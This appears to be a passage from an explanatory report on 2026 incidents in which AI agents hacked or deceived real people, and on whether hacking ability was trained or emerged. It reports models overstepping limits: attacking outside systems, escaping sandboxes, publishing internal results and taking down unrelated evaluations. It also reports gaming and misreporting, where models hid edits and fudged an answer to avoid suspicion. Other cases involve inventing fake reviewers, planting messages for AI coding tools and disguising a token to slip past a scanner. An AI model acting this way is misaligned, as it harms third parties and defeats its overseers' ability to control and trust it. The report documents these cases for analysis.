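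To get the change approved, the agent invented more identities, emailed the maintainers under those names and sent them files. It also planted messages for AI coding tools, in case one could be tricked into running the code or accepting the change.

Someone whom SC Media identifies as Sinan Can Demir, aged 24, then warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent publicly denied this, posted a supportive review from a second account, and thanked that account for the independent check. It had planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that the two comments would not look coordinated. According to AISI, the agent also edited some of its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

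The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. According to Scientific American, AISI's report describes this incident as the clearest example the institute had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

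The word "potentially" matters because AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. But the agent clearly intended its readers to believe false claims, such as that a second person had reviewed the code. The task did not call for inventing a reviewer, which is very different from exploiting a weak password.

#### Agents that used each other's leftovers

One agent left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Something similar had happened on a far larger scale before the attack on Hugging Face, but this time the messages were public.

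OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's run also depended partly on an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol tried to get around limits on account recovery and on how many requests it could make. In its second unsanctioned action, Sol exposed a server in its test environment to the public internet. The server held attack material meant for the simulated target. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. These actions were much milder than Mythos 5's, and none was meant to deceive a person.

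#### Was this predictable?

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had switched off the classifiers and placed no restrictions on the network. This is a fair criticism of the test's design, and AISI concedes much of it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. But the design does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found nothing of this kind in 112 of the 122 runs, which had the same open connection. The access made the behaviour possible, but which model was running also seems to have mattered a great deal.

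AISI's security team learned of the problem from unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents while they worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

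### Told to escape

In one earlier incident, the model had been asked to do the most dramatic part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test in which a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured computer and told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email.

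Both the escape and the email were therefore requested. They show that the model could escape, which is what the test was meant to find out, but they are little evidence of whether it would have tried without being told to.

The model then posted details of its escape method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic calls this an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". The user had asked only for a message to one person. Details of a working escape could also be useful to somebody else.

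One step is harder to classify as requested or unrequested. To send its message, the model gained broad internet access from a system that should have been able to reach only a few approved services. Anthropic lists this among the more concerning actions that followed the escape. But the user had asked the model to find a way to contact someone outside, so it seems more reasonable to count the access as part of the request, even if the model obtained more than it needed to send one email.

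The escape was also more limited than it sounds. The model was controlling a computer separate from the one it was running on. It did not gain access to its own weights (the files it would need to run independently of Anthropic) or to any of the company's internal systems.

### Outside hacking tests

Models have also taken similar unrequested actions in tests that didn't involve hacking, so being told to attack something can't be the only explanation.

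BrowseComp tests whether a model can answer difficult questions by searching the web, but the model isn't meant to find the test's own answers there. In early 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on this test after flagging unintended solutions to 11 problems in the multi-agent version and 3 more in the single-agent version. When it blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems, the model still got 8 right, so the effect on its score was small. The figures alone don't show how often the model went looking for the answers rather than coming across them in an ordinary search.

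Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents when its own staff used early versions of Mythos Preview. When an employee asked the model to prepare some code, it published the result on the open internet, which the employee had not wanted. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation that had stopped being useful, it took down all similar evaluations running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases, the model found and used credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

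In rare instances, the model also tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method the instructions prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that it should make sure the final figure was not suspiciously accurate. Another time, it found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history.

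Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and clear attempts at concealment were rarer still. These attempts were most frequent when the model lacked access it needed or a fault prevented it from finishing, much as in the Irregular incidents. Anthropic adjusted the training and saw no equally severe behaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic advised the companies receiving the model not to use it where such actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

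#### The result that should have stayed on Slack

An internal OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox to submit its work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

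OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit their results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its results.

Unlike in the other cases, somebody had, in a sense, asked for the public post. The model had two conflicting instructions and chose the wrong one. That could have passed for an honest mistake if the sandbox had not then blocked the model. The block should have settled which instruction applied, and nobody had asked the model to get around it. Earlier models had hit the same block and given up on the submission. This one differed mainly in that it kept trying and was capable enough to succeed.

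OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the idea. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, produced one of them and credited OpenAI's submission. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the contest arguably benefited, but the submission disclosed internal research and OpenAI could not undo that.

The same model later tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised an access token. The model then disguised the token to get it past the scanner. It was open about this purpose, both to the user and in its reasoning, unlike the Mythos 5 agent on GitHub or the early Mythos Preview. OpenAI had difficulty because its controls checked one action at a time, and each step could appear acceptable on its own.

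After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. In replays of some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model looked through other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

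OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It published this report on 20 July, the same day it discovered that agents in its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face.

### The main cases side by side

| What the model had been told | What it did without being asked | Effect | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No internet access (false); no limits on where to look | Attacked a real business with nearly the same name as its target | User data and credentials taken, records changed or deleted | Claude Opus 4.7 |
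| Same | Published malicious software on a public registry | 15 outside systems installed it; model entered a security company's database | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Same | Broke into systems near its vanished target | Files downloaded, remote-control script left behind | Anthropic research model |
| Same | Entered an outside party's machine after failing to quit the task | Administrator access gained, one person's private information read | Early Claude Opus 4.6 |
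| No internet access (false) | Attacked a real website that shared its target's name | Site operated with found credentials; no wider effect known | OpenAI model, not named |
| Unclear; the test should have been offline | Broke into another company | Changes to the company's systems, according to an unnamed source | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |
| Internet available; no rules for its use | Tried to get malicious code into a public project by deceiving people | Maintainer refused; brief access to one person's isolated environment | Claude Mythos 5 |
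| Same | Used another agent's token, opened outside accounts, put attack material online | None known | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Escape and message the researcher | Published details of the escape | Details on obscure public websites | Early Claude Mythos Preview |
| Answer questions by searching the web | Reached some answers by unintended routes | Test scores corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Post results only to Slack; contest rules said GitHub | Broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub | Internal result made public and reused by others | OpenAI long-running model |

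## Were the models trained to hack, or did the ability come with other training?

Anthropic says the ability came with other training, at least for one model. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, largely because of how well it could hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the improvements that help a model repair software weaknesses also help it exploit them.

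There is fairly strong evidence that general training adds a lot of hacking ability. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview got its ability only in this way, mostly because training a model "explicitly" to hack can mean different things. If hacking ability comes with programming ability, every sufficiently good coding agent will have it, and a developer can't prevent that by leaving hacking out of the training. But if developers trained for it, they chose to build at least part of the ability behind the 2026 incidents.

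### Why programming skill carries over

Attacking a program is mostly ordinary technical work. It starts with reading the program and finding a place where its behaviour differs from what its author intended, as programmers do when debugging. A model that is rewarded in training for repairing broken software has to learn to follow unfamiliar code and notice cases the author overlooked. Some of those faults affect security, and anyone who understands one well enough to fix it already knows much of what an attacker needs.

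Turning a known flaw into an exploit, a working attack that uses it, takes much more work. The attacker has to keep track of many conditions that must hold at once, and often has to combine several small effects, each useless alone, into a larger one. Better reasoning helps here because, as in a long proof or a difficult piece of engineering, one wrong assumption invalidates every step after it.

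Autonomy matters because hacking attempts rarely work the first time. The agent has to run its attempt, read the error, revise its guess and try again, possibly for hours. Software suits this process because the agent can check for itself whether an attempt worked. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt was little more than a request to find a vulnerability, and the model then worked on its own. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left it running overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning, so the expertise must have come from the model.

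If this account is right, a better model should also gain most on tasks that need the longest chains of correct steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers some support, reporting a clear advance in building exploits but a much less certain one in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. The number of flaws companies reported rose steeply after Mythos Preview came out, but so did spending on looking for them.

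### Two meanings of "emergent"

Carlini and colleagues write that the capabilities "emerged", a word with a disputed history in this field. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) uses "emergent abilities" for skills that smaller models did not visibly have and that developers may never have aimed for. That definition combines how suddenly a skill appears with what caused it. But a skill may appear abruptly or grow slowly and visibly, whether a developer trained it directly or nobody aimed for it.

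Academics have mostly disputed whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

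Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeed. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for the same arithmetic answers, the jump became a fairly smooth curve.

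#### A task with twenty steps

Hacking is especially prone to this effect because an attack usually works only if every part of it works. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent must get all of them right, and each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself 20 times, or *p*²⁰:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 20 |
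| --- | --- |
| 80% | about 1% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

A tester who records only finished attacks would see one model that can't do the task, another that sometimes can, and a third that usually can. Yet the third model's success rate on each step is only four percentage points higher than the second's.

The same arithmetic shows why autonomy is so valuable. Take the agent that succeeds at 80% of steps, and let it notice each failure and try that step once more. If the second try is independent of the first, its success at each step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing rises from 1% to about 44%. The agent is no better at any single attempt and has only learned to check its work and try again. (Real failures are often less forgiving, since an agent that fails because it misunderstood something will probably fail the same way twice.)

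AISI's 32-step range is a real case of roughly this kind. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, but its lead looks smaller when measured by steps. AISI found that it completed 22 on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 98% and 95% per step, which would give Mythos Preview about a 46% chance of finishing and Opus 4.6 about 22%. With ten runs each, three successes for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.6 are compatible with those chances. So a difference of two or three percentage points per step could, in principle, explain why only Mythos Preview finished, though the real steps surely differ in difficulty.

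#### How much of the jump is real

Other comparisons of the two models show a similar pattern. Carlini and colleagues ran them on about 7,000 entry points in public software and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. They also asked both models to build exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, and on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component.

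| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's 32-step range | Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's 32-step range | Finished runs out of 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Public software | Crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Public software | Full control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym (898 tasks) | Flag captured through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
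| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Complete exploits | 0 | 21 |
| Firefox | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

Mythos Preview's scores range from a third higher than Opus 4.6's to a little over double on measures that give credit for partial or easy successes. On measures that count only complete attacks, Mythos Preview achieves a substantial number, compared with almost none for Opus 4.6. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's work would lead us to expect this pattern.

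But scoring doesn't explain everything. ExploitBench checks 16 separate capabilities on the way to a full exploit, so it should reveal steady progress if there is any, and it does reveal some. Every tested model could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to get further. The next barrier stopped all of them except Mythos Preview, which passed it on more than half the flaws. Cheng and colleagues call this barrier a "capability cliff", and it suggests that the steps of a real attack differ greatly in difficulty. A model can improve for some time without any visible effect if it still can't do one difficult step.

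Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly combines many tests and extends the trend. Epoch AI merged about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). This is a real acceleration, though less dramatic than a rise from 2 exploits to 181.

Anthropic has tracked a measure with no pass mark, the amount of simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In 2025, Anthropic found that this amount was doubling about every 1.1 months and expected the trend to level off eventually. By May 2026, the doubling time had fallen to 0.7 months for models since Claude Opus 4.5. Even this measure is less smooth than it looks, since the 2026 version contained only 12 exploits and Mythos Preview led mainly by being the only model to succeed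 at all of them.

Such trends give a fair idea of overall progress but are less useful for predicting when a model will get past a particular barrier. Network defenders need that prediction more urgently, because an attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may have achieved nothing.

### Evidence that general training produces hacking skill

Training on thousands of hacking exercises could also have produced Mythos Preview's gains over Opus 4.6, so the gains alone don't show that Anthropic's explanation is right, though they are often cited in support of it.

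Simple memory can't explain some of the results. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have read the answers. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Cheng and colleagues also quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, who had once discussed an exploit privately with another expert and dismissed it as too complex. The model carried it out, although Lee says there was no public information on the technique. But a model that had only practised on similar problems might also manage this, so these results are evidence of skill but don't show where it came from.

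OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) also links general progress to hacking ability. It presents a version of GPT-5.2 further optimised for programming. OpenAI's later figures are weakly consistent with the link. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored within two percentage points of each other on two programming tests and were almost level on capture-the-flag challenges, at 67.7% and 67.4%.

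#### Taking the hacking material out

The best public evidence comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which removed hacking material from a model's training and measured the effect. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement-learning tasks used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and did not want it to exceed what freely available models could already do.

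The company then compared this model with a similar version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test in which a model must find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The version without the cuts scored 90.5%, the version with them scored 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

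The new version gained about 57 percentage points over its predecessor without the cuts and about 48 with them. Removing the material that one would expect to teach hacking most directly therefore left roughly five sixths of the improvement, which is hard to explain unless general training contributes a great deal.

Hacking material may still matter. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and a gap near the top of a scale can reflect a larger difference in skill. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If it cut hacking material only from the new training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and the 81% success rate overstates what general training can do alone. Filters are also imperfect. Ordinary code contains many security fixes and comments explaining them, and removing all of them would probably damage the programming skills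 Moonshot wanted to keep.

#### A possible counterexample

Kimi K3's results suggest that the skill does not always carry over fully. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its US counterpart, put K3 well below the leading American models at building exploits. In a simulated attack, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American comparison. One possible reason, raised in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation.

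Companies block many hacking requests, so a developer copying another model's answers would presumably collect plenty of good programming and not much hacking. A model trained on those answers could be much weaker at hacking than at programming, and might look like a strong programmer without having all the underlying skill. But the joint study did not control for general ability when it compared hacking ability, so K3 may just have been a weaker agent. The later jump to 81%, with the hacking material removed, makes it less likely that K3 was weak mainly because it lacked such material.

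### What "explicitly" leaves out

Read literally, Anthropic's statement denies only that the company set out to give Mythos Preview these particular capabilities. It leaves open how much the model learned about security along the way. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* drops this qualification and claims that Anthropic did not train the model on "security-related tasks" at all. Carlini and colleagues did not write that, and it is probably not strictly true.

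The training text almost certainly contained security material. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Descriptions of known flaws, solutions to old hacking contests and the code of security tools are widely available online. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and filtering the data, but does not say in that description whether it filtered out security material or added more.

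It is harder to tell whether the model also practised security tasks. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that Claude's success in capture-the-flag challenges had been a by-product of building generally useful assistants, and that it no longer wanted to rely on this. A small research team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws in code, repairing them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

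Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. The score on this test of breaking into systems thus doubled while Anthropic was training for defence. General progress must account for some of the gain, but Anthropic did not publish results for a version without the team's work, so outsiders can't tell how much that work contributed.

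This work seems to have continued. Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, an undated job advertisement online by January 2026, is for a "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) team. The team is part of the group that leads the company's reinforcement learning and has contributed to every Claude release. The team's engineers design training tasks and add them to production training runs. The stated purpose is defensive, covering secure programming and fixing flaws, though the advertisement lists experience with capture-the-flag competitions as an advantage.

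The advertisement doesn't name the models that received this training, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was one of them. It does show that, before the April statement, Anthropic had the means and the intention to train its models on security work. If Mythos Preview received this training, the statement could still be accurate, because training a model to find and repair flaws isn't explicitly training it to attack. But Carlini and colleagues themselves argue that improvements in repairing flaws carry over to exploiting them. If they are right, any such training would be one source of the model's attacking ability, and "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" would be an incomplete explanation of it.

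#### Developers that do train for it

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) describes the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first model OpenAI placed in its "High" category for hacking ability. It scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, about ten points more than GPT-5.2-Codex. But it also gained 13 points on a test of command-line work and 26 on one of general computer use, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the hacking gain came from security training and how much from the model becoming a better agent. OpenAI's description covers only finding flaws, so it is unclear whether the model also practised exploiting them.

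Moonshot removed hacking-related reinforcement-learning tasks, so it must have had them, and the version that scored 90.5% presumably trained on them. These disclosures suggest that by 2026 some security training was common among leading developers, although they described it in different ways, usually as defensive.

This evidence does not settle whether the models in the summer's incidents were trained to hack. The April statement concerns Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5 or the other Claude models involved. OpenAI's disclosures about training its internal research model leave open whether that training included hacking. In several of the Claude incidents, the techniques were so basic that the models would hardly have needed special training.

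### What an outsider can check

Anyone with access to a model can measure how well it hacks, but finding out why is much harder because very different training can produce the same score. Others cannot even repeat Moonshot's comparison unless the company also shares the version without the cuts, which it did not want to release.

A list of the training tasks, with the share devoted to security, would answer the simplest part of the question about Mythos Preview. The model's hacking scores at several points during training, alongside what it was practising at the time, would be more informative. Epoch AI's analysis gives a partial view of this by distinguishing an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some part of the training between the two raised the model's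 ability a good deal. Anthropic's general description of the later training says the goal was an assistant that behaves according to the company's published values, but doesn't list the tasks the model practised.

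## Did developers see the abilities and the behaviour coming?

Developers had been preparing for models that could hack, and they described in advance most of the hacking abilities that models showed in 2026. These abilities arrived months earlier than most forecasts that gave dates had implied. Developers' plans hardly covered a model hacking third parties without being told to, even though several developers had already seen milder cases of this.

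### The level of ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, is the clearest early record of a developer's expectations. It lists levels of dangerous ability and the precautions OpenAI will take at each. The following spring, according to AISI, the best models could still barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. OpenAI later revised the framework to focus on the safeguards it expected more capable models to need.

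A model reaches the "High" level for hacking if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or if it gives meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company. It reaches "Critical" if it can build such attacks against many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. These definitions described in advance much of what models did in 2026. They commit OpenAI to act if a model reaches either level, but give no dates for when OpenAI expects that to happen.

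OpenAI came closer to a dated forecast on 10 December 2025, when *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that success on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity capability. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it placed at that level. The warning was accurate, but a large part of the rise had already happened when OpenAI issued it.

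Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports part of OpenAI's explanation, which was that models could now work on their own for longer, making brute-force attacks (trying again and again until something works) more practical. GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance* reports that OpenAI thought defended systems would still detect such attempts. The attack on Hugging Face fits both ideas fairly well. The agents took thousands of actions, most of which failed, and Hugging Face detected the agents, but only after they had got into its production systems.

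On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, the next level up, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security controls. If OpenAI had expected these results in August, it would presumably have had the controls ready. But it had also revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack less than three weeks earlier, so it may have tightened security as much because of the attack as because of Astra's scores.

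### The date

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023, so its records are the best public guide to whether the timing was predictable. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, measured hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to finish them. The tasks that models could finish half the time grew from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling in length roughly every eight months. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. The report also found that models still struggled on cyber ranges. In one range with nine flags, they increasingly found the first but seldom the second or third. Four months after the report, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack.

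By February 2026, the AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for task length to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, task length grows about 5.9 times in a year, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months. The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason in writing before they answer first appeared. The trend in the December report goes back to 2023, so part of the change may come from the choice of starting date.

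Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The exact margin is unknown because the tests had too few difficult tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process. METR had a similar problem with its own tests. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that measurements at this level were too uncertain for precise comparisons or for extending the trend.

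Outside forecasters also underestimated progress in hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. The median forecast was close on most of the five benchmarks, but too low on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The best Cybench score was 35% when respondents made their predictions. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%.

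These forecasters can hardly have been biased against AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A few dozen explained their answers. Some of them cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They misjudged what developers would report, so the 20-point miss probably overstates how badly the whole group judged the technology.

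People also underestimated AI progress in fields other than hacking. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (the forecasters with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic.

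One forecast concerned software tasks, which AISI considers related to hacking but broader. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached that level in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Todd's estimate of six hours by the end of the year was closer. Todd attributes some of the early misses to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. Anyone planning for hacking ability in late 2025 also had to choose between AISI's long-run trend and the steeper recent one.

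### Was Mythos Preview as capable as Anthropic said?

A model can also seem ahead of schedule because its developer exaggerates its abilities, as sceptics suspected with Mythos Preview. AISI's results are an important outside check. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. That is a strong claim, but narrower than some of the worried reactions in April suggested. The test ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first.

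A newer version of the same model did better, finishing the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step range in 6 of 10, up from 3. The AI Security Institute notes that a large jump in ability does not always require a new model release. Early testing is therefore a less reliable warning than it appears, because results can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

The two versions also help to explain a public argument about GPT-5.5. Some people pointed out that OpenAI's model matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the earlier Mythos Preview, which really was about level with GPT-5.5, while others relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. AISI's 32-step range shows the same pattern. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, exactly as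 often as the first version of Mythos Preview. (A difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts could easily be chance, so Epoch AI's case for the later version depends more on harder tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench.)

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined index. Someone extending that trend would have expected its level of ability around November 2026 (90% interval: July 2026 to May 2027). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The two models' intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Epoch AI expects the same conclusions to hold for Mythos 5, which scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on hacking tests.

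There is better reason to be sceptical about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen, and included up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic's programme for partners. The security startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

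The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Improvement is hard to show on a single, unusually clean codebase, but the result suggests that models had become good at finding flaws before most people noticed. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. It can often build an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of work.

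### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had made the discoveries separately. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

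The companies had looked for such weaknesses. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act, so they must have thought a discovery was possible. The statement does not indicate how likely they thought it was.

Their schedules suggest that they did not expect it this soon. Both had planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The old schedules probably had more to do with when quantum computers might arrive, and were not forecasts of AI progress. Still, a company that expected AI to find serious weaknesses by late 2026 would have had good reason to move sooner.

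Two separate discoveries within a few months also make it less likely that one company just got lucky. The statement notes that American developers are not the only ones doing this research, which implies that others could make similar discoveries. Outsiders can't yet judge how big an advance this is. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a model went beyond its instructions, so the announcement is relevant to how fast ability is growing but not to unprompted use.

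### What testers did not expect

These forecasts and thresholds deal with what models can do, and none gives a figure for how often models will attack outsiders without being told to. OpenAI's December 2025 warning was mainly about people misusing its models. The precautions it described included training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting malicious users and giving vetted defenders special access.

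By August 2026, OpenAI's precautions were very different. For Astra, it introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning during training and testing and can trigger an interruption. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside testers. Many of these precautions would help protect the public from the model itself, whereas the earlier ones mostly protected the public from users. This change is good evidence that OpenAI had not planned adequately for unprompted attacks, even though its first framework was almost three years old.

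AISI has been the most open about being surprised by how far its agents went in July, and about having doubted that models with alignment training needed explicit limits. It wrote that deception in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently, and that it had never before seen these risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

There was some reason to trust alignment training, since five of the seven models AISI tested in July stayed within bounds. But AISI already used detailed network controls in all its tests except the hacking ranges, where an agent's actions were likely to be most dangerous.

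In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that models pursued sub-goals on the way to larger aims, which it treated as a sign of growing autonomy. Its work on loss of control examined whether models could copy themselves to other computers or deliberately underperform in tests, and it found no evidence of models attempting either spontaneously. Tests for these two behaviours would not have revealed a model that deceived a stranger while trying hard to complete its assigned task.

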